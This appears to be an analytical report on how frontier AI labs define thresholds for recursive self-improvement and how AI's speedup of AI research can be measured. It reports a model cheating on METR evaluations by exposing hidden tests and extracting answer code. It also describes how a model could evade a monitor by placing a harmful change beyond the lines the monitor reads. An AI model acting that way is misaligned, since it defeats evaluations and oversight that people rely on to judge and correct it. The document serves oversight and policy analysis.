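OpenAI has since taken a firmer line on full RSI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quoted a company blog post saying that full RSI should not be pursued "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision should depend partly on informed democratic choices. The 2025 framework leaves the decision to OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee.

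At the High level, OpenAI's only specific requirement for self-improvement is stronger security. For High cyber capability, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. This seems backwards, or at least incomplete, because a model that does AI research has more opportunity to tamper with its successors.

Google ties its levels to a security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 adds measures such as preventing anyone from accessing the model's weights on their own, and level 4 adds isolated storage for the weights and better-protected data centres. But Google can accept weaker security if, for example, it matches what others apply to similar models. Neither CCL requires Google to stop developing a model once Google judges the security adequate.

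Anthropic's planned measures for its own threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development activity, AI checks of those logs for trouble, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. In April, before it said it had met the threshold, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched the security projects.

Anthropic separately lists more demanding standards for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. Under these standards, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even state-backed users or thieves couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and neither could its own staff, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves, taking into account that AI systems might have manipulated the evidence.

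Anthropic has promised to delay development in only two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it must match those measures. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether either situation applies. It may pause at other times but isn't obliged to.

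### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added its first AI R&D threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic then had to meet its ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them.

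Anthropic defined the AI R&D-5 threshold as observing or projecting two years' worth of progress in one year for the world's most capable model, based on the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that pace at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth in compute, 2.8-fold gains from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after the main training run. Two years at that pace would be 35 squared, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

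The threshold was less precise than it looked, because the threefold figure was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had estimated twofold instead, the threshold would have been about 550. The numerical test also applied regardless of why progress had sped up, so a large increase in spending on chips could in principle have met it.

However, the duties were stricter than today's. AI R&D-5 required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop states from stealing models. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic couldn't yet provide, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable until it could.

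Under the old rule, Anthropic also had to show that a model was safely below a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would act as though the model had passed it. Under version 3.4, it considers the threshold met only if it determines that one of the two routes applies, so it no longer treats a doubtful case as having met the threshold.

This mattered because a doubtful case had already arisen. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which partly served as an affirmative case. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety framework two weeks later.

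In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the framework mainly because preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected and because some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It pointed out that RAND considers its own highest security level "currently not possible".

Thezvi approved of Anthropic admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but still considered them broken promises that other people had relied on. Both points have merit. Promising the impossible does little for safety, but Anthropic could have narrowed its promise to what it could deliver alone. Instead, it made most of its remaining duty to delay depend on its competitors.

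Version 3.4 no longer has an entry-level researcher test. A separate threshold covers misaligned AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, including systems that could manipulate the training of their successors. This threshold fits the danger better than the entry-level test did. But Anthropic's main duty under it is to describe the situation in its Risk Reports, and the company does not guarantee that it will keep the risk low.

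Version 3.0 kept the doubling but described it loosely, as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could refer to the progress of AI or to the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, that April, Anthropic specified that it meant the progress of AI. This was reasonable, since the danger comes from faster progress, but it made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's engineers have rated themselves about four times as productive with Claude, so if the threshold had referred to productivity, the company might have met it based on those self-ratings alone.

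Anthropic said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy. In the policy's changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it defined the threshold.

The July revision, version 3.4, addressed the case where AI speeds up research just enough to offset a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because progress might continue on trend without accelerating. That decision is right if the aim is to detect the start of a runaway loop. But AI might be doing most of the research in such a company, with many opportunities to sabotage it, and Anthropic would have to rely on its misalignment threshold to cover that risk. Anthropic conceded that the AI R&D threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

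By then Anthropic had also replaced the fixed 2018–2024 baseline with the two it uses now. The old baseline was out of date and included some very different kinds of model. But outsiders could look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, while only Anthropic can say what it would expect without AI.

### A critique of OpenAI's Critical level

In May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement would take effect too late, that OpenAI would be judging itself, and that nobody could measure whether a model had reached the level.

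In the complaint about timing, the critic first dismisses the superhuman research agent as a threshold because by then a model would already be better at AI research than the best humans. For the remaining threshold, the fivefold speedup, the critic takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that progress jumps straight to five times its old pace and stays there. On these assumptions, the critic says, about three years of progress would build up before OpenAI had to stop.

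The arithmetic is slightly off. Six months at five times the 2024 pace gives 2.5 years of progress, including half a year that would have happened anyway. If "several" means three months, the total is only 1.25 years. But a real speedup would probably be gradual. If the pace rose steadily from one to five times normal over the preceding six months, those months would add 1.5 years, bringing the 2.5 years to four. Three years is a fair rough figure, though it doesn't follow from the critic's own assumptions.

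The critic also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. But if Anthropic waited to observe a full year at double speed, two years of progress would accumulate, not much less than the 2.5 years under OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's wording can apply much earlier mainly because it counts expected progress. The higher factor is more harmful after a company has crossed the threshold, because at five times the old pace, each month managers spend deciding what to do brings five months of progress.

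The critic points out that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement, say how to compare releases, or specify the number of months. This criticism is hard to answer because OpenAI tracks a category only if it can measure the relevant capability, so by its own rules it should have a method.

The critic also suggests that a fivefold speedup might be lost in measurement error. The evidence is an Epoch AI estimate of how fast pre-training algorithms improve, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about 3.2 times the bottom, so a fivefold change would stand out, although the critic is right that gains made after pre-training are harder to measure. A twofold change could easily be missed. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup has a similar problem, as its range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two but is well below five. The objection is therefore a bigger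 problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold one.

The charge that companies certify themselves is well founded. The critic found outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. Anthropic and Google also make their own formal decisions on whether they have met a threshold. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't overrule the company.

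The critic adds that OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic had a similar clause in 2025.

OpenAI's best defence is that reaching Critical halts development. A company can justify a higher bar for stopping work than for publishing a report, and is more likely to actually stop if the evidence is unmistakable. OpenAI also has the High level, which is supposed to prompt preparations well before Critical, but High requires only better security. If OpenAI attached stronger duties to High and defined its terms, a factor of five for the final halt would be much easier to defend.

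The critic proposes replacing OpenAI's wording with a halt when models reach a two-month time horizon on METR's tests, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is roughly how long the critic thinks a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The proposal is clearer but still imprecise, because two months could mean about 350 working hours or about 1,460 calendar hours. The difference is two doublings, or seven months at the growth rate the critic assumes. Testers would also need plenty of tasks that take a skilled person two months. A time horizon measures ability, so a company could speed up a great deal by giving models thousands of shorter tasks long before they reached the limit.

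### Choices for a drafter

Evaluators can, in principle, test whether a model meets an ability threshold before anyone uses the model for research. But the threshold's definition either describes an ability that arrives too late, such as that of a superhuman researcher, or describes a job that stops existing as AI takes over parts of it. An effect threshold captures the danger more directly and still works if humans remain involved, but the company has to let AI speed up its research before it can observe the speedup. Using both thresholds, with either one sufficient, requires some extra evaluation work but seems worth it.

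A baseline taken from a fixed historical period lets outsiders check the result, but it becomes outdated, and progress in that period may have been unusually fast or slow. An estimate of progress without AI is closer to what the drafter wants to know, but it relies on a calculation that the company can adjust. Anthropic uses both, which protects against false alarms. A drafter who worries more about missed alarms could require a doubling relative to only one baseline.

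The choice of number trades early action against clear evidence. A factor of two gives more time to act, but people may argue for months over whether it has been reached because the measurement is within the margin of error. A factor of five would be less open to dispute but would leave less time. A threshold that says only "substantially" leaves whoever makes the determination to pick a number later, when more money is at stake.

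Letting forecasts count toward the threshold is probably the easiest way to gain time, but it also means that the company can meet or avoid the threshold by changing its forecast. Anthropic doesn't say how far ahead it looks or how confident it has to be, though a drafter can specify both in one sentence.

Doubt about the cause calls for a low standard of proof, because it may take a year to separate the effect of AI from that of extra chips and staff. Doubt about whether the company has reached the threshold at all raises a separate question about who should bear the burden of proof. A company that has to prove it is still below the threshold will sometimes take precautions it didn't need. If others have to prove that the company is above it, they will need internal data that the company may not want to share. An outside body could decide instead, but it would need the same data and a way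 to resist pressure from the company, which it may depend on for access.

If meeting the threshold has severe consequences for a company, the company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't met it. Milder consequences make an honest determination easier but achieve less. This is a good argument for increasing the duties in stages and for writing the safeguards before anyone needs them. OpenAI has promised to halt until it has specified a standard, which gives it a strong incentive to specify one quickly.

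A drafter who accepted these drawbacks might write: "The company has met this threshold if an independent reviewer with full access to its research data considers it at least 30% likely that, within six months, the company's best models will improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed significantly, and finds it plausible that automation is a major cause." The clause would still need to name the index used to measure improvement, and someone other than the company would need to choose a replacement when the models become too capable for that index to measure.

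## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A reviewer applying such a clause would have to judge how fast the company's models are improving and how much of that improvement comes from AI. Nobody can observe AI's share directly, because there is no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare with.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its use of coding agents, separates the inputs to research (such as agents, staff and computing power), the process that uses them, and the outputs, which are better models. A gain at one stage may not lead to a gain at the next. A company could double its spending on agents without finishing its experiments any sooner, or finish them sooner and learn nothing that improves the next model. The evidence that is easiest to control, such as a timed test on a fixed task, is also the least direct evidence about outputs.

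### Tests on research tasks

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

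The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code and face the same checks. The speedup multiple itself means little, as Anthropic acknowledges, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code is. If 98% of the running time is waste, a perfect optimiser can make the program 50 times as fast. If engineers have already cut the waste in a real training program to 20% of its running time, the same optimiser can make it only 1.25 times as fast.

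In another test, Anthropic let agents design their own experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0% (the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor) to 100% (it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers). Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One possible reason is that agents with a numerical score can try many ideas and keep whatever raises the score, including tricks that work only in the test. Humans had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

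Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

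Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly. In 127 moments when the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher makes a poor choice one time in four, these rates imply that Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 31% of the time (0.25 × 64% + 0.75 × 20%). The judge also had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had followed it.

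Experts can judge open-ended research better than an automatic score can, but tests that rely on expert judgment are slow and small. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can do all the engineering and still produce research that experts won't accept.

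METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer, so one would expect models to be better at coding than at choosing a research direction.

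OpenAI's internal figures come from work its researchers needed done. OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

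Because success rates differ this much between jobs, the average can change even if the agents don't. Agents given equal numbers of these three jobs succeed about 46% of the time. If monitoring grows to half the work and the other two jobs fall to a quarter each, the same agents succeed about 55% of the time. A company that publishes such figures should therefore also show the trend for a fixed mix of tasks.

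### METR's time horizon

Because tests differ so much in difficulty, METR uses human working time as a common scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, and the 80% horizon is always much shorter.

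For example, OpenAI's October figures show a 46% chance of success in the shorter band, or odds of 0.85 to 1, and a 35% chance in the longer band, or odds of 0.54 to 1. If the typical task length is 2.8 hours in the shorter band and 5.7 hours in the longer one, each doubling of length multiplies the odds by about 0.63. At that rate, the odds would be 1 to 1 (a 50% chance) at about 2.2 hours and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) at about 16 minutes. Ramez Naam's adjusted estimate for OpenAI's 80% horizon is also 16 minutes.

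The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmarks imply. This seems right at 80%, but at 50% the growth is only a little slower than on METR's benchmark. These figures are rough, because each curve is based on two points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, but the choice of success rate clearly matters. A 50% success rate may be fine when a researcher can check the result in a minute, but an agent working unsupervised needs to be far more reliable.

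Anthropic notes that the 50% horizon on METR's own tasks, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR then began to run out of hard tasks, even though in January 2026 it had increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. METR gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

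Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, an upper bound of more than five years of full-time work.

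METR didn't trust any of the three values. Counting cheating attempts as failures can understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes treats exploits as real solutions. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best judgement available, but an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret an unclear result is likely to miss a sudden break from it, which a threshold for recursive self-improvement (RSI) is supposed to detect.

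METR released a new set of tasks in November, including much longer and more open-ended ones. In the full title of the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

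A task that takes a working week on METR's scale may take much less time for the person who would otherwise do it. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. This could explain much of his 33-fold gap between benchmark estimates and OpenAI's real tasks, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of about three.

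Some published horizons are estimated from capability indexes rather than measured in tests. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon has roughly doubled with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a relationship of this kind to estimate from Anthropic's internal index that the best models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. A reviewer shouldn't count such an estimate and the index behind it as separate evidence.

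### Uplift trials and staff surveys

An uplift trial tests whether people get more done with AI. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

That finding is now old, and newer data in a February progress report by METR (2026) point towards a speedup. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI, a problem that gets worse as AI improves. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated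 the benefit.

Surveys are cheaper and have produced much larger numbers. The fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff comes from a March poll of 130 people on its research teams. Anthropic asked how much output they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because it excludes work people took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

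Infobae reported that by October, employees answering informal Slack polls were estimating an uplift of up to 12 times. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual uplift is not the same as the acceleration of a whole company.

AI can speed up one task much more than it speeds up the whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding five times as fast, the coding takes 8 days and the project takes 68, an overall speedup of about 1.47 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, a speedup of about 1.67 times.

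Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude was writing so much code that human code review became a bottleneck. If the extra review adds 10 days to the example, the project takes 78 days and the speedup drops to 1.28.

If the fourfold claim were true, the project would take 25 days. Even with instant coding, the team would have to cut the other 60 days of work to 25. So the claim can be true only if AI was already helping a great deal with the rest of the research, or if coding is much more than 40% of the job.

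### Company activity measures

Companies can count what their staff and agents do without asking anyone's opinion. The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure covers only lines merged to production. Lines that can't be traced to Claude are counted as not written by Claude, though some of them were generated automatically rather than written by a person.

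Claude can write most of the code without reducing the amount engineers write themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, each engineer still wrote 1.6 times as much code as before (20% of 8). But Claude's code could have been long, repetitive and of little value, and Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

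Some of the extra work wouldn't have happened without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic did not get its next model four years sooner, because without Claude it would probably have left most of the errors alone.

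Increases in code volume can also be short-lived. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. Adoption led to a large but temporary increase in the amount of code, and a lasting increase in complexity and in warnings from automatic code checks. An AI company's engineers may handle these problems better, and Anthropic's staff broadly think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. Still, a reviewer who looked only at the first month after a tool was adopted would probably overestimate its effect.

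Spending on agents has also risen quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, up 105%. Researchers presumably think the agents are useful, but the company pays for them, and the figures don't measure how much of the work proved useful.

According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude's AL4 work (most of a task, under human supervision) rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as the raters, and they might have credited Claude with work that people did.

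Rater bias could explain some of the rise only if it grew over time. If the raters had wrongly promoted 10% of lower-level tasks to AL4 throughout, at least that share would have shown up in February. As researchers delegate more, the records contain longer accounts of what agents did and perhaps less about the conversation in which a person chose the approach. A newer rater might also give higher grades than an older one. Anthropic could check both possibilities by having people grade a random sample without seeing the model's grades, and by having the same rater grade the February and August records.

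Equal increases in the index also produce unequal increases in speed. Suppose AI does some share of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. At 26% the company would work 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), at 50% twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. Going from 80% to 90% would double the speed, while going from 10% to 20% would raise it by only an eighth. AL4 work still takes up people's time, so the real gains would be smaller. Thezvi cites Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. That forecast depends most on the last few per cent, which are hard to predict from six months of data at the low end of the scale.

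### The slope of aggregate capability

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is how quickly a company's models are improving. A single benchmark is not enough to measure this, because models soon approach the maximum score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

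The ECI avoids this problem by estimating a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model that together best fit all the available scores. Old and new models can then be compared on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

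This measure includes everything that affects the models, but it is sensitive to the analyst's choices. Lorica reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. A single outstanding model can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and one breakthrough adds another 7. It gains 21 points that year, 1.5 times the usual rate, even if it returns to 14 the next year. Thezvi thinks that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have argued that Mythos Preview was such a one-off jump, but that the newer internal models rule this out.

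An index can rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. An analyst who says that progress has doubled is assuming that a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as lower down. The historical link between ECI points and training compute gives this assumption some support, but that link could weaken if the newest benchmarks mostly test work that is easy to check.

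### Leading and lagging indicators

Test results and time horizons can be leading indicators of the pace of progress, because a company can measure them before a new model has done much research. Surveys, code counts and automation levels change once staff are using the model. The slope is a lagging indicator, because an improvement made in January may not appear in a finished model until May, and an analyst needs several models to be confident of a new trend.

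| Measure | When it changes | How it can rise without faster progress | How it can miss faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-task tests | Before much research use | The company trains its models on similar tasks | The test leaves out the ways people and agents work together |
| Time horizon | Before much research use | The model cheats, or a few long tasks decide the result | Agents speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks |
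| Uplift trials | During use | Participants choose tasks that suit AI | Participants hold back tasks they won't do without AI |
| Staff surveys | During use | People overrate their own speed | People compare AI with last month's tools, not with no AI |
| Activity measures | During use | Agents produce more work of little value | An important idea takes very little code |
| Capability slope | Months later | The company buys more chips, or new benchmarks suit its models | The best models are missing from the data |

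The main uncertainty with a leading indicator is how much a model's ability will speed up research. A model may do very well on training code but make little difference to a company that is waiting for chips. A lagging indicator measures a speedup that has already happened, but the reviewer still has to work out what caused it and whether it will last. Comparing the two kinds of indicator is more useful than averaging them. If a company records its test scores and automation levels now, it can compare them with its rate of progress six months later and learn how much weight to give them next time.

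### Why a faster trend does not show its cause

AI companies have been adding computing power and staff while giving more work to AI. All three should make models improve faster, so any of them could explain a steeper trend. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

METR dismissed faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company also needs compute to test its ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%.

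Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. Suppose AI doubles a company's effective labour, and the company doubles its research compute in response. The rate of progress then doubles. AI alone would have raised it to 2^0.55, or about 1.46 times the old rate, and so would have produced 46% of the increase.

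But we can also start from the doubled rate and take away the company's AI while keeping the extra compute. Progress would then drop from 2 to 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so AI seems to account for 63% of the increase. Both calculations are correct, because credit can't be divided uniquely between two inputs that multiply each other's effect. Even perfect data wouldn't settle whether AI's share was 46% or 63%.

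An estimate of AI's contribution can also include the progress that came from extra compute, if the company bought that compute because of AI. Including it seems reasonable when judging whether a feedback loop is under way, which was I. J. Good's question, because better AI did lead to faster progress. Separating the effects of AI tools and compute makes more sense when choosing a policy. Tadepalli points out that if compute explains the faster progress, the case for rules that restrict research compute is stronger, since they would slow progress even if a company kept all its AI tools.

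Timing adds to the uncertainty. METR thinks AI is causing most of the acceleration today, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, according to passages quoted by thezvi. A line fitted to the whole year covers both periods, so it can't separate them.

OpenAI's staff survey allows a rough comparison of AI with compute and headcount. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing 30% of compute cuts progress by 15%, so the agents would have to raise progress by about 17% to offset the loss. Losing 40% of headcount cuts progress by 24%, which would take a 32% rise to offset.

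These estimates are well below a doubling and far below what the fourfold self-ratings would suggest. They would agree, at about 23%, if the exponents were 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour, which would make compute more important than Greenblatt assumed. The answers are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and some researchers may have imagined going back to older agents instead of having none. But people may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel.

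A company could get better evidence by giving a new model to half its research teams, chosen at random, six weeks before the others, while holding each team's compute and headcount fixed. The difference between the groups would show what the model adds at that level of compute, and would depend less on researchers' impressions of their own speed. Teams share code and ideas, so some of the benefit would spread to the teams without the model and make the measured difference too small. A longer delay would give clearer results but could slow the company's research more, and researchers who refuse to work without AI would be as much of a problem as they were for METR.

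## Setting an early-warning level below the threshold

The pace of model improvement is a lagging indicator, so a company that relies on it may not learn that it has crossed its threshold until months later. Safeguards also take time to build. Frontier safety frameworks therefore include levels below the main threshold, meant to make the company investigate more closely or act sooner. Whether such a level helps depends on how far below the threshold it is and what the company must do when a model reaches it.

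### Alerts, tracked levels and lower tiers

An alert threshold gives a developer time to act before a model reaches a main threshold. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. A model that crosses the alert threshold might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment, but it isn't necessarily dangerous yet.

A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) marks a smaller danger that is already present. Google added TCLs in April 2026 for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that the aim was to spot less extreme risks sooner, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google updated that month.

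Google's levels for biological and similar weapons show the difference. A model that could help a poorly funded group carry out a small attack has reached the TCL, and Google has to reduce that risk now. If the next version might help with a far larger attack, the current model has probably crossed the alert threshold for the CCL as well. But a model could reach the TCL without being close to the CCL.

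When a company sets two tiers for the same capability, the lower one carries lighter requirements. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires stronger security, while its Critical level requires a halt. Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 level required less security than AI R&D-5. A lower tier can also serve as a warning, but its distance from the next tier may be unrelated to how often the company tests its models or how long it needs to prepare.

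### Google's procedure

Google first decides whether a model needs a full assessment. A new frontier model gets one before its first external release. For a later version, Google looks at basic facts such as size and benchmark scores, usually after a round of post-training (the training that follows the main run). It repeats the full assessment if the version has improved enough to undermine the reasons for considering the model safe.

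The assessment centers on early warning evaluations, which test for the dangerous ability itself. Google gives the model tools and extra computing power during the tests, so the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. For AI research, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models, particularly at a scaling experiment and at speeding up a training program, but its overall score was well below the alert threshold.

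Google can also use expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed an alert threshold, and for AI research it can use evidence of how much its own work has sped up. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, with help from outside experts "as needed", and then write a response plan. Most plans apply the safeguards that would be required at the CCL.

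Under the plan, Google may instead move the alert threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. For example, suppose the alert is set at a score of 50 and a model scores 55, but experts find that it did well only on short, familiar exercises and failed at everything resembling real research. Raising the alert to 65 might then be sensible, because a score of 50 indicated less research ability than Google had thought.

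The option to move the alert in this situation is new. In Google's previous version, from September 2025, the plan for a model still quite distant from a CCL could involve extra capability assessments. The first version, by Google's AI laboratory (Google DeepMind, 2024), was stricter. If a model crossed the alert before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests. Google can still lower an alert threshold or test more often when progress speeds up, but over two years it has reduced what an alert requires it to do.

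Google is more cautious at the CCL itself, where it applies safeguards as a precaution if it can't rule out that a model has reached the level. Google DeepMind did this in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, until further analysis convinced it that the model was below the CCL for biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's older policy took the same approach to doubtful cases, but its current one doesn't.

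### Why Google's lower level for AI research measures stealth

Google's TCL in this area, the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, is based on those two abilities rather than on research ability. A model reaches it when Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control if there were no extra safeguards. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. For example, a model might work out that a monitor reads only the first 200 lines of each file, and put a harmful change on line 300.

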